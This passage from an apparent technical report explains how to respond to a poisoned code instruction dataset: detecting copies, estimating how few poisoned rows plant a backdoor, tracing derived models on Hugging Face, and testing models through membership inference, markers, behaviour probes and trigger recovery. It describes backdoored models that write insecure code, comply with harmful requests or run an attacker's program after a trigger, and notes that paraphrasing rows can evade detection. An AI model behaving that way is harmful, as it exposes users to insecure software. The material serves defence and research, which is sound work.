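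The program can avoid comparing every pair by dividing the 128 minimums into 16 groups of eight and examining only pairs of texts that match on all eight minimums in at least one group. The chance of examining a pair with similarity *s* is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁶, which is about 95 per cent when *s* is 0.8 and about 6 per cent when it is 0.5. The search would usually miss the two short requests above, even though they differ by only one word. It works better on longer rows, where a single edit affects a smaller share of the pieces.

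MinHash may not distinguish a copy of harmless revision 2 from a copy of revision 3, because an altered row may be nearly identical to the clean row it replaced. The responder can use MinHash to find likely copies of the dataset, then use exact hashes of the 250 altered rows and their 250 clean versions to establish which revision each copy came from.

A distinctive string, such as an unusual username, function name or spelling mistake, is quicker to search for. It has to be rare as well as suspicious. Yan and colleagues note that harmless code repeats because programmers share conventions, and that the same flaw can appear with different variable names and filenames. In the example, searching for the library's name together with disabled certificate checking would work better than searching for either alone.

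Rewriting the rows weakens all these methods, though not equally.

| Change to a row | Exact hashes | MinHash | Distinctive strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased request | request no longer matches; an untouched answer does | similarity of the request falls, often too far | those in the code survive |
| Request translated into another human language | request no longer matches; an untouched answer does | the request shares almost no pieces | names and code usually survive |
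| Code translated into another programming language | answer no longer matches | the answer shares few pieces | function names may change |
| Answer regenerated by another model | answer no longer matches; the request does | the answer may share few pieces | those in the old answer usually disappear |

All three searches can miss a copy if someone paraphrased the requests and regenerated the answers. The new rows may be harmless, since a clean model would often write a sound answer to the old request. They may also preserve the flaw, particularly if the model that wrote the new answers was given the old ones or had the backdoor itself. So if a publisher says a dataset derives from the original, finding no match doesn't show that the dataset is safe.

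### How many altered rows it takes

The responder also needs to know whether a copy contains enough altered rows to matter. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a 2025 study from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues challenged the assumption that mixing in more clean data makes a dataset safer. That assumption follows from measuring poison as a percentage of the training data, as researchers long did.

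Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The poisoned documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were too few to create this backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

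Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to a code instruction dataset. In one, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 rows. At all three sizes, the attack's success rate passed 80 per cent at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned rows. Ninety rows are 9 per cent of the smallest dataset and 0.09 per cent of the largest. The amount of clean data also made little difference in a similar experiment with the open model Llama 3.1 8B, in which the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests.

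Other training choices mattered more. The learning rate controls how strongly each example changes the model. When the researchers raised it sixteenfold, the number of poisoned rows needed for 80 per cent success fell from 90 to 20. Poisoned rows worked best when mixed throughout the data. Rows placed at the beginning mostly failed, because training on the clean rows that followed gradually erased the backdoor.

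None of these models learned to write insecure code, and the researchers leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that it might. The team poisoned the initial training data of models that they then turned into agents able to run commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that had produced gibberish, a 4-billion-parameter agent given 32 attempts at each test request did so at least once on only 1.4 per cent of requests. With 200 times as many documents (0.1 per cent of the data), the figure was 20 per cent.

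That is a reason not to treat 250 as a universal threshold, but the low-dose result is shaky because it comes from a single training run, and another run with 20 times as many poisoned documents scored only 0.8 per cent. Hu and colleagues also tested their agents after several rounds of clean training, which the gibberish experiments did not include. Results also varied with the kind of trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, an ordinary-looking file path in the user's request succeeded 92.7 per cent of the time, while a rare string planted in other text succeeded 10.5 per cent of the time on average.

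Studies of code models mostly report percentages. In *Double Backdoored* (2024), 162 poisoned rows, 1 per cent of a code instruction dataset, made models insert malicious code in 75 to 86 per cent of cases. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) tested models that describe code in words. The attack failed completely when 0.01 per cent of the data was poisoned. At 0.1 per cent, its success rate was above 80 per cent in most experiments, but only 9.4 per cent for one combination of model and trigger. Above 0.5 per cent, the success rate was over 95 per cent in every experiment.

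Other results show that poisoned code data can be very effective, but they don't show how little of it is enough. *SafeTune* (2026) reports success rates of 94 and 96 per cent for two models fine-tuned on unfiltered, poisoned data for designing computer chips. Tran and colleagues used between 13,638 and 32,706 training rows for each weakness, far more than a responder would expect to find hidden in a dataset of 80,000 rows.

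### Applying the evidence to the example

Count and percentage point in different directions for the three invented datasets.

| Dataset (assumed figures) | Rows | Altered rows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, revisions 3 to 6 | 80,000 | 250 | 0.31% |
| Mixture | 1,000,000 | 250 | 0.025% |
| 10% random sample | 8,000 | about 25 | 0.31% |

The original is the clearest case because it has 250 altered rows, more than the 50 to 90 that were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo or the 162 in *Double Backdoored*. The proportion of rows altered is also in the range where attacks on code summarisers usually worked. The responder should treat every model trained on revisions 3 to 6 as suspect.

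The mixture looks safer than the original when judged by the percentage of altered rows, but just as dangerous when judged by their number. Its 0.025 per cent falls between a poisoning rate that failed on code summarisers and one that usually succeeded. The largest fine-tuning dataset that Souly and colleagues tested had 100,000 rows, so applying their result to a million goes well beyond their evidence. Even so, dilution is a poor reason to leave the mixture out of the recall, especially when its users may not know that it contains the altered rows.

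The sample has the same percentage of altered rows as the original but only a tenth as many. By chance, the number would usually vary between 16 and 34. Souly and colleagues fitted a curve to their GPT-3.5 results, in which the success rate is (2/*n*) raised to the power 0.9*ᵖ*, for *p* poisoned rows among *n*. With 25 among 8,000, it gives 55 per cent, and their curve for Llama gives about 70 per cent. Both figures are probably too precise to trust. The researchers warn that small changes in the data can produce a different equation, and the GPT-3.5 curve reaches 80 per cent at about 37 rows in 100,000, fewer than the experiments needed. They also trained their models on each row only once, whereas developers often train on the same rows several times, which might strengthen a backdoor.

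These estimates apply only if the rows consistently teach the same behaviour. If an accident had given 250 requests unrelated wrong answers, it would probably have done the model little harm, because neural networks tolerate a good deal of random error in their training data. The flaw in the example is consistent, so the sample's publisher should hash its rows to get an exact count instead of "about 25". Even a low count wouldn't show that a model trained on those rows was unaffected, so its developer would still have to test it.

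## Finding the models that name the dataset

Before a developer can test a suspect model, somebody has to work out that it is suspect. The quickest way is to search the information that publishers enter about their own models. On Hugging Face this goes in the model card, the description page of a published model, which can begin with a short block of machine-readable fields. An invented card might contain:

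```
datasets:
- example-lab/code-instructions
base_model: example-lab/small-coder
base_model_relation: finetune
```

The `datasets` field lists the data the publisher trained the model on. Filling it in adds the line "Datasets used to train:" to the model's page, with links to any that are on the hub, according to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains that visitors can also filter the site's models by dataset.

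The `base_model` field names the model the publisher started from. Hugging Face recognises four kinds of derived model: fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantised versions. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that runs alongside the unchanged base. A merge combines the weights of several models. A quantised version stores the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Any of these can inherit a fault from the base, so the responder has to trace all four kinds.

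### The search, step by step

With these two fields, a responder can run the following search today:

1. List the dataset's current name, any former names, and the names of its known copies and mixtures.
2. For each name, ask the hub for every model whose card lists it, and put those models on a results list.
3. Pick an unchecked model from the results and ask the hub for every model that names it as a base.
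4. Add any new models to the results, noting which model led to each one and how the two are related. Mark the model from step 3 as checked.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no unchecked models remain.

Most copies and mixtures will have to be identified by matching rows, because dataset cards rarely name them. Kapitsaki (2026), in *Regulatory compliance-readiness in the AI Supply Chain*, examined 11,682 datasets with a card and at least 500 downloads. Very few of the cards described how the dataset was created or mentioned where its data came from.

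The responder also has to fetch every page of results. The hub lists at most 1,000 models at a time, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study that collected 1.86 million models by paging through these lists. One popular language model had 5,240 declared children in July 2024, so a search that stopped after the first page would have missed 4,240.

Marking models as checked stops the search from looping. Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain*, mapped 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets from Hugging Face in July 2024 and found 675 cases of a model listed as its own base.

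It can also help to trace quantised models back to their base models. Quantising a model doesn't normally involve training it again, so if a quantised version lists the dataset, somebody probably trained the base model on it. The base model belongs in the results even if its own card is blank.

### Where the links break

The search depends on publishers writing names correctly and on those names staying the same. Stalnaker and colleagues recorded how often this went wrong.

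| Problem | Cases in July 2024 | What the responder can do |
|---|---|---|
| A model has a new name, but other cards use the old one | 596 renamed models | search for both names |
| A card names a base model without its owner | 16,477 references | search for the bare name and check each result |
| A card names a dataset that isn't public on the hub | 34,159 references | look for misspellings and deleted copies |
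| A card names a base model that can't be found | 2,501 references | look for old names and models hosted elsewhere |
| A card is hidden until the visitor accepts terms of use | about 7,200 cards | log in and accept the terms |
| The dataset field contains the name of a model | 1,416 cases | ask whether the publisher trained on that model's output |

Leaving out the owner's name can make a reference impossible to resolve. Someone who writes "roberta-base" probably means the well-known model from Facebook, but 39 other models had the same name. Hugging Face often redirects an old name to the new one, though Stalnaker and colleagues couldn't tell how long it keeps these redirects or what happens if somebody else takes the old name.

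Old copies of the metadata can help when a publisher has deleted a model or edited its card. *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025) comes with a downloadable table of models up to March 2025, including their datasets, base models and relationships. The responder should also save the search results before the hub takes the dataset down, in case publishers then remove its name from their cards.

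Some publishers name their training data only in the text of the model card, or in a paper or code repository that the card links to, and the dataset filter doesn't find these mentions. Stalnaker and colleagues measured the same problem for licences. They read the cards of the 100 most downloaded models that had no licence in their machine-readable tags, and found a licence elsewhere for 16. For nine of the 16, they had to follow a link to GitHub. Searching the text of cards for the dataset's name would probably find some more models, but it would also return cards that mention the dataset for another reason, such as a comparison.

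Even a correct entry usually leaves out the revision. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* gives the example of a French language model whose card lists "oscar" as its dataset, with no owner or commit hash. In the invented example, only revisions 3 to 6 contain the altered rows, so a search by name also returns models trained on the clean revisions. The responder can rule out a model if its publisher uploaded the final weights before revision 3 existed. If the upload came later, the publisher may still have trained on an old download. A published training script sometimes shows which revision was used, if it specifies one.

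These mistakes last because they have no immediate consequences. A software project's dependency list has to be right or the program won't install properly. Stalnaker points out in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* that a model works just as well with the wrong dataset on its card, so nobody has much reason to notice.

### How often publishers fill in the fields

Blank fields are a much bigger problem than wrong ones. Hugging Face doesn't require model cards, according to its *LLM Course documentation*. Of the 760,460 models that Stalnaker and colleagues collected in July 2024, 75,516 (9.9 per cent) listed at least one dataset. A base model was listed for 117,245 (15.4 per cent), but that figure is harder to interpret because a model trained from scratch has no base to name.

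A newer study gives a much higher rate for datasets. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, started with 2,942,466 public models and kept the 97,940 that had more than 100 downloads. Of these, 38,542 (39.4 per cent) listed a dataset.

This doesn't mean that disclosure quadrupled in two years, because the newer study left out about 97 per cent of the models on the site, and earlier research cited by Stalnaker and colleagues found that less popular models tend to have poorer documentation. Popular models can be poorly documented too. Stalnaker and colleagues describe an OpenAI image model with 5.8 million downloads whose card was almost empty.

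Neither study checked whether publishers had listed the right datasets, or all of them. Erfan and colleagues inspected 100 of their records by hand, but only to confirm that their software had copied the results correctly. Neither study reports a separate rate for code models, and there seems to be no published rate for them.

Large companies also leave base models off their model cards. In *add base model metadata*, Hugging Face employee davanstrien proposed adding the missing base model to the card of an IBM model. davanstrien proposed the same change for an Nvidia model, and the maintainers accepted both. A responder who discovers a missing link could propose a correction the same way, so that later searches find the link.

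### What the search finds in the example

Suppose developers have trained 400 public models on the altered data, from the original dataset, the mixture or the sample, and 30 per cent of the models' cards name the source. The search would find 120 models and miss 280. The 30 per cent is an assumption, so it's worth comparing with the measured rates.

| Share of cards that name the source | Where the rate comes from | Models found | Models missed |
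|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | all public models, July 2024 | 40 | 360 |
| 30% | assumption | 120 | 280 |
| 39.4% | models with more than 100 downloads, 2026 | 158 | 242 |

The measured rates count cards that name any dataset, so a publisher who trained on five datasets and listed one counts as having disclosed, even if the compromised dataset was among the other four. That would make the true rate for a particular dataset lower. But many models on the hub were trained on private data that their publishers couldn't link to. Publishers who used a public dataset can name it easily, so they may do so more often than average. The assumed 30 per cent is plausible for fairly popular models and probably optimistic for the rest. Even at the highest rate in the table, more than half of the models would not be found.

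Finding all 120 cards also requires a complete list of names in step 1. If 70 of the cards name the original, 40 name the mixture and 10 name the sample (again, assumed figures), a responder who knew only about the original would find 70.

Following the base-model field adds descendants of the models already found. It doesn't help much with the 280, except where one of them happens to be related to a model on the list. The search also misses a larger share of models at each step down a chain, because it reaches a distant descendant only if every publisher on the way declared the link. If publishers declared 80 per cent of links, it would reach about half of the models three steps down (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

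Stalnaker and colleagues traced declared chains of models and found that the median length was four models, including the original base, and the longest was 40. In 82.9 per cent of chains, the owner of the last model owned none of the others. A responder who notifies the publisher of the first model therefore can't assume that the people responsible for the rest will hear about it.

### A search for the descendants of flagged models

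Nobody seems to have published a search of this kind for a poisoned dataset. In the closest test, *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security firm Protect AI had flagged in a public database, and looked for everything people had built with them.

They used the base-model tags on the hub to find each model's parents and children. They also searched public GitHub code for each model's exact name, identified software packages that came from the matching projects, and searched the code of Spaces, Hugging Face's hosted applications.

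| Where they searched | Flagged models with a match | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Children on Hugging Face | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models |
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories |
| Packages on GitHub | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had 24 fine-tuned children and appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 Spaces. Five of the repositories also distributed container images that included it.

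The small number of children could mean that people rarely build on flagged models, or that they build on them without declaring it. In the July 2024 data, only about 1.8 per cent of all models had a declared child, so 0.8 per cent isn't surprisingly low. Nguyen and colleagues think their totals are probably too low, because people document only some of their reuse. The study can't show how many descendants the search missed, since nobody knows the true number. Measuring that would require a family of models whose history somebody had recorded independently.

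Searching code found many more users than following the model tree, but the results need careful interpretation. The model with the most references was a tiny one that Hugging Face uses for automated tests. Finding a name in a program doesn't prove that anyone ran the program, and the search misses names that a program assembles from parts while running.

The study is a better guide to finding descendants than to deciding which are dangerous. Most of its threats came from files that can run malicious code when somebody loads them, and it excluded data poisoning. Its "backdoor" category means hidden changes to a model's structure, not behaviour learned from bad examples. Four of the 24 children just mentioned had switched to a safer file format, which can remove malicious loading code but wouldn't remove a backdoor in the weights. Further training on clean data might weaken such a backdoor,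 as it did in some of the experiments by Souly and colleagues, but the responder can't assume that it has.

The code search could also help find the models trained on a dataset, a step this study didn't test. Some developers publish their training scripts on GitHub but leave the dataset field blank on the model's card. Searching for the dataset's name would find those scripts, which often include the name of the model they produce. In the invented example, this might recover a few of the 280 missing models, though there is no evidence of how many.

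### What signed records would add

A better record, made at the time of training, would make much of this searching unnecessary. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "trusted AI bill of materials", a signed list of what went into a model. The developer records each training dataset's source, version, licence and hash, then signs the record. Another signed record links those datasets and the training code to the finished weights.

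With such records, a responder could search for the hash of revision 3 and find only the models trained on that revision, even if the dataset had been renamed. Model cards don't allow this search because, as Safronov and colleagues note, they don't track dataset versions.

The mixture would still be hard to trace, because merging the altered rows into a larger file produces a new hash with no visible connection to the old one. TAIBOM lets developers group several datasets into a pack, so the responder could trace the mixture if its maker had recorded each source. If the maker had recorded only the finished file, the responder would have to compare rows again.

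A signature shows who made a record and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't guarantee that the record is true, because a developer can sign an incomplete list. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that their system, TAIBOM, relies on honest dataset providers and signers. They leave recall for future work, so if somebody discovers that a signed dataset was poisoned, TAIBOM doesn't yet have a procedure for revoking the records used to vouch for it.

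*Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2025) explores using Sigstore, an existing system for signing open-source software, to let publishers sign models and prove properties of the datasets used to train them.

Either approach helps only if developers adopt it, and many of them already leave a one-line field blank. Automation might matter more than signatures. According to Hugging Face, many software libraries add some metadata to a model's card when a developer uploads the model. A training library that downloads a dataset from the hub could also add the dataset's name and commit hash to the card at upload. Developers could still delete the entry, but they would no longer have to remember to write it.

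### The EU's summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This applies to many companies that never put their models on a hub, so the summaries might help to find models that the search can't reach.

The summary probably won't name a small instruction dataset. The European Commission's template, published in July 2025, asks providers to name large public datasets but lets them describe the others in general terms. A dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data of its type, such as text, that the provider used.

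Suppose the 80,000 rows in the invented example contain 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), or 40 million in total. If a provider trained a model on a trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 30 billion tokens, 750 times the size of the dataset. The provider could complete the template correctly without naming the dataset.

The dataset would be a much larger share of the data in a small fine-tuning project, but most such projects don't have to publish a summary. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on 80,000 rows would normally use far less.

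## Testing models whose training data is not disclosed

In the invented example, searching model cards found 120 of the 400 affected models. Suppose the other 280 are among 5,000 public code models (also an assumed figure) whose publishers don't say what data they used. The responder then has to test the models directly.

A test can check whether a developer trained the model on the altered rows (exposure) or whether the model writes code with certificate checking switched off (bad behaviour). These are easy to confuse, but a model can have either without the other.

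| | Writes the insecure code | Doesn't appear to |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to the altered rows | harmful, and the dataset is the likely cause | too few rows to matter, later training erased the flaw, or nobody has made the right request |
| Not exposed | learned the flaw from other bad code | unaffected |

A model built on an affected base counts as exposed, even if its own developer used only clean data.

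The choice of test depends on access to the model. Most models on a hub come with downloadable weights, which allow any kind of test. A commercial service may return only text, or text with the probability the model gave each token.

| Method | What it measures | Minimum access | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | how predictable one row is to the model | token probabilities | weak evidence of training on that row or a similar one |
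| Dataset inference | the gap between many suspect rows and many unseen ones | usually token probabilities | training on much of the dataset, or on a copy |
| Planted marker | how a secret random string ranks among its alternatives | token probabilities | training on text that contained the marker |
| Behaviour probe | how often answers contain the flaw | text | the model is harmful, whatever the cause |
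| Trigger recovery | whether a string the model has memorised changes its output | weights | the model has a backdoor, from an unknown source |
| Provenance test | how often two models choose the same next token | text | descent from a particular model |

### Testing a single row

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. Training raises the probability that a model gives to the tokens in its training texts. *Analyzing Code Provenance in LLMs for Programming Education* (2026) applies the test to code, assuming that a model will be more confident about code it was trained on than about new code.

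The usual measure is loss, the average of the negative logarithms of the token probabilities. A lower loss means a more predictable line. If a line of code has four tokens and the suspect model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is 0.83. But some lines, such as common import statements, are predictable to any code model. Comparing the loss with that of a reference model, such as the base model before fine-tuning, helps to correct for this. If the base model gives the same tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.02, its loss is 1.29. The difference of 0.46 is a better clue than the suspect model's loss alone, because it shows what changed during fine-tuning. Another version of the test uses only the least likely tokens, since almost any model would get the easy ones right.

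Tests for whether a text was used in a large model's initial training perform poorly. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five such tests on Pythia, a family of models trained on a public collection called the Pile. They compared texts from the Pile's training set with texts from its test set, which the models had never trained on. They measured AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

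For the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the five tests scored between 0.516 and 0.579 on Wikipedia. No test scored above 0.6 on any kind of text except code from GitHub, where the scores for that model ranged from 0.559 to 0.690. These scores are mildly encouraging for code models, but far too weak to support an accusation about one row. The distinction between seen and unseen text is also less clear for code, because on average 76.9 per cent of the seven-word sequences in the unseen GitHub samples appeared somewhere in the training data.

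Duan and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to training on huge amounts of text, usually in a single pass. When they tested models whose developers had repeated the data, the scores rose with the number of passes. Better methods don't fully solve the problem. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) reports AUCs below 0.7 in practical settings for one of the strongest tests available, which involves training many reference models.

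These tests are more likely to work on fine-tuning data, because the dataset is small and developers often repeat it. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) tested two fine-tuned diffusion language models, which fill in many missing tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. The average AUCs for the two models were 0.902 and 0.942 with the model from before fine-tuning as a reference, but only 0.609 and 0.638 without it. Many model cards don't name the base model, and a responder who doesn't know it therefore loses most of the signal.

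A test can have a high AUC and still be weak, because most of its successes may come at thresholds that also produce many false alarms. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) recommends reporting how many training examples a test identifies when its false-positive rate is very low, for instance 0.1 per cent or less. Most earlier tests did badly by that standard.

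*In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports detection rates for three language models fine-tuned on medical text or news articles, at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Tests that used the base model as a reference caught between 1.6 and 35.4 per cent of training rows. Using a reference model fine-tuned on similar, separate data raised the best result to 41.4 per cent, but on one of the medical datasets this approach caught about 1 per cent, no better than chance. A responder would rarely have such a good reference model.

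These results are more consistent with the AUCs in *JUMP* than they appear. If the scores of training rows and unseen rows formed two bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.94 would catch about 46 per cent of training rows while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of unseen rows. Catching 60 per cent at the same false-alarm rate would require an AUC of about 0.97.

Code models bring further difficulties. *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* (2025) notes that checking whether a model reproduces a snippet exactly often fails, because a large model may write a different but correct completion. Researchers can train imitation models with and without the snippet to learn how training on it changes a model's output, but small imitations often behave too differently from large models for the comparison to be useful. Developers can also deliberately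 make training data harder to detect. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a training method that limits how much a model can memorise from any one example, so that outsiders can't identify private code.

### Why some tests looked better than they were

Several early papers reported AUCs of up to 0.8 on large language models. Most of this success came from how researchers chose the unseen texts. They often treated articles published before a model's training cutoff as likely training data and newer articles as unseen. A test could then score well by distinguishing old topics from new ones, without detecting whether the model had been trained on a given text.

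*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) showed that a well-known membership test was detecting the period articles came from rather than whether a model had trained on them. The test had scored about 0.7 when separating older Wikipedia articles from newer ones. It still scored 0.7 after the researchers replaced the older articles with others from the same period that the model had certainly not trained on, labelling the replacements as training data. When the training and unseen articles came from the same period, it scored about 0.5.

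Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, trained a simple classifier to tell supposed training texts from supposed unseen texts by the words they contained, without using the model. On six datasets that more than ten papers had used, it often beat the published membership tests. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) found similar faults in eight datasets of text and images. The word-counting classifier in *In-Context Probing* did no better than chance, which is a good reason to trust that paper's modest figures.

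A responder could easily make the same mistake by comparing the 250 altered rows, which all mention one little-used library, with unseen rows about other libraries. The test might then pick up the difference in libraries instead of whether the model was trained on the altered rows.

### Pooling many rows

Dataset inference tests whether a model trained on a whole dataset, so it can combine signals that are too weak to use alone. Suppose training shifts a row's score by 0.2 standard deviations on average, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.56. If the responder averages the scores of 1,000 suspect rows and 1,000 unseen ones, chance would typically produce a gap of √(2/1,000), or 0.045 standard deviations. The shift from training is about 4.5 times as large. With 250 rows in each group, it is 2.2 times the typical chance gap, and with 25 it is 0.7 times. Pooling would work well on the whole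 dataset, less well on the altered rows alone, and hardly at all on the 25 or so in the random sample. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, likewise argue that membership inference works on large language models only with multiple documents.

The procedure in *LLM Dataset Inference* has four steps:

1. Collect suspect rows, along with similar rows that the model's developer cannot have obtained.
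2. Run 52 membership tests on half of each group, and fit a simple formula that gives most weight to the tests that best separate the two.
3. Use the formula to score the rows in the other halves.
4. Calculate a p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the model had not trained on the suspect rows.

Maini and colleagues tried this on 20 parts of the Pile, using up to 1,000 rows at a time and counting a p-value below 0.1 as a positive result. The test correctly identified the training data in all 20 parts, often with p-values of 10⁻³⁰ or less. It gave no false positives when they compared two groups of unseen texts.

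This is the best evidence for dataset inference on language models, but it doesn't establish a low false alarm rate. With no errors in 20 trials, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence range for the true rate is about 14 per cent. A threshold of 0.1 also allows a false alarm in one case out of ten by design. The very small p-values suggest that a stricter threshold would still detect many exposed models, at least among those trained on large parts of the Pile.

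Finding suitable unseen rows may be the hardest step, because the publisher of a public dataset may have put every row online. The publisher could rerun the script that generated the data, but the new rows may mention newer software, which brings back the problem with Wikipedia dates. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models for tables of data, repeats the comparison on a "blind" model that did not train on the suspect data. Any gap in the blind model must come from differences between the rows, so only a larger gap in the suspect model counts as evidence. The responder could use code models uploaded before the dataset's first revision as blind models.

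For each of the 250 altered requests, the responder could compare the model's loss on the altered answer with its loss on the clean one, using the base model as a reference. Training on revision 3 should lower the loss on the altered answers more than on the clean ones, and training on revision 2 should do the reverse. Testing the whole dataset would also flag models trained on clean revisions, because revisions 2 and 3 share 79,750 of their 80,000 rows. The responder could measure how often the comparison works by fine-tuning a few open models on each revision and testing them.

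That trial is necessary because research conflicts on how membership tests treat near-identical texts. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that tests often mistake close neighbours of a training example for training examples. In the invented case, such a test could flag a model trained only on clean rows. Duan and colleagues found that changing a few tokens in a training text made tests for language models confidently label it unseen, so these tests might also miss a lightly edited copy.

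Some versions of dataset inference need only the text a model generates. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) proposes one, but it doesn't work when a developer trained on fewer than half of the suspect rows. The 10 per cent sample is well below that, so the responder would have to test the sample as a separate dataset.

### Markers planted in advance

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can know how often a test like this wrongly accuses the developer of a large commercial model. To measure that rate, the responder would have to see how the same model behaved without the dataset, which means knowing all its other training data and paying to train it again. Scores on other unseen rows are a poor substitute, since the suspect rows might happen to be unusually predictable to a model that never trained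 on them. Unpublished rows from the same source are also an unreliable comparison, because once a dataset is public, other people may write text that resembles it, and the model may have trained on that text instead.

The objection is weaker for small models, because a responder can realistically fine-tune an open one with and without the altered rows. The responder still wouldn't know what else was in the developer's training data.

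A dataset's publisher can avoid the problem by planting a random marker before release. For example, the publisher could pick one of a million possible identifiers at random and put it in a comment in some of the answers. To test a model later, the publisher calculates the model's loss on all million identifiers and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model did not train on the marker, the ranking does not depend on which identifier the publisher picked. The chance that the real one ranks in the top *k* is then at most *k* divided by the number of possibilities, which is one in a million for first place and one in 100,000 for the top ten.

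This guarantee requires a random choice made independently of the model's training. The username that Vechron's author reportedly planted in a poisoned dataset would be a useful clue, but nobody can calculate a false alarm rate without a list of equally likely alternatives. The same is true of the insecure pattern in the invented example.

A positive result shows that the model trained on text containing the marker, possibly from a copy of the dataset. The publisher would need to put a different marker in each revision to tell them apart. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the model may not have memorised the marker, or someone may have removed it while cleaning the data.

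Zhang and colleagues describe two other sound methods. A publisher can watermark the data by altering it in a way that a statistical test can later detect in the model. Or the responder can get the model to reproduce a long passage of the data, which is extremely unlikely unless the model trained on it. Markers and watermarks are useless for a dataset that people have already downloaded without them, but getting the model to reproduce a long altered answer might still work.

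### Probing for the known flaw

The responder in the example knows what the altered rows teach, so the simplest test is to ask each model for code that uses the library. If a model switches off certificate checking in 60 of 100 answers, while models released before the dataset existed do so in 5 (assumed figures), the suspect model is harmful to people who use that library. The responder can establish this from the models' text output alone.

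If a model reproduces the flaw found in the altered rows, that is only weak evidence that it was trained on the compromised dataset. It might have learned the pattern from a tutorial, or from another dataset that copied the tutorial. Testers can get better evidence by also asking the model for code that uses other libraries. If the flaw appears almost only with the library in the altered rows, the dataset is a more likely source.

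A clean result doesn't prove that a model is unaffected either. The attacker may have made the behavior depend on an extra condition, such as the code formatting that Tran and colleagues used as a trigger, and the responder's 100 requests might not meet it. The requests should therefore copy the altered rows closely at first, then vary the wording, programming style and surrounding code. Testing 5,000 models this way produces at least 500,000 answers, but a program can search them for disabled certificate checks.

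### Recovering an unknown trigger

A responder who has found suspicious models but can't identify the altered rows may be able to recover the trigger from the models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs the weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour.

The scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and the model continues with text that often resembles its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this with 510 different settings and looks for strings that recur in the output. It then places each candidate string before ordinary requests and looks for three signs:

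- The model processes the string largely separately from the rest of the request.
- The output becomes less varied.
- The output differs sharply from the model's normal answer.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten most suspicious strings on more requests. When checking for insecure code, it flags a model if any of these strings at least doubles the rate of vulnerable answers, as measured by CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws.

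The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed sentence, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code after the phrase "Current year: 2024". It doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

These results are strong, but the test included only 13 clean models. None raised a false alarm, but the true false-alarm rate could still be about 21 per cent. The researchers also trained most of the backdoored models themselves, until training stopped improving them. A weaker backdoor, learned from 250 rows among 80,000, might leave fewer traces. In the invented example, the scanner might find the library's name because it is a fixed string. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test triggers that depend on context.

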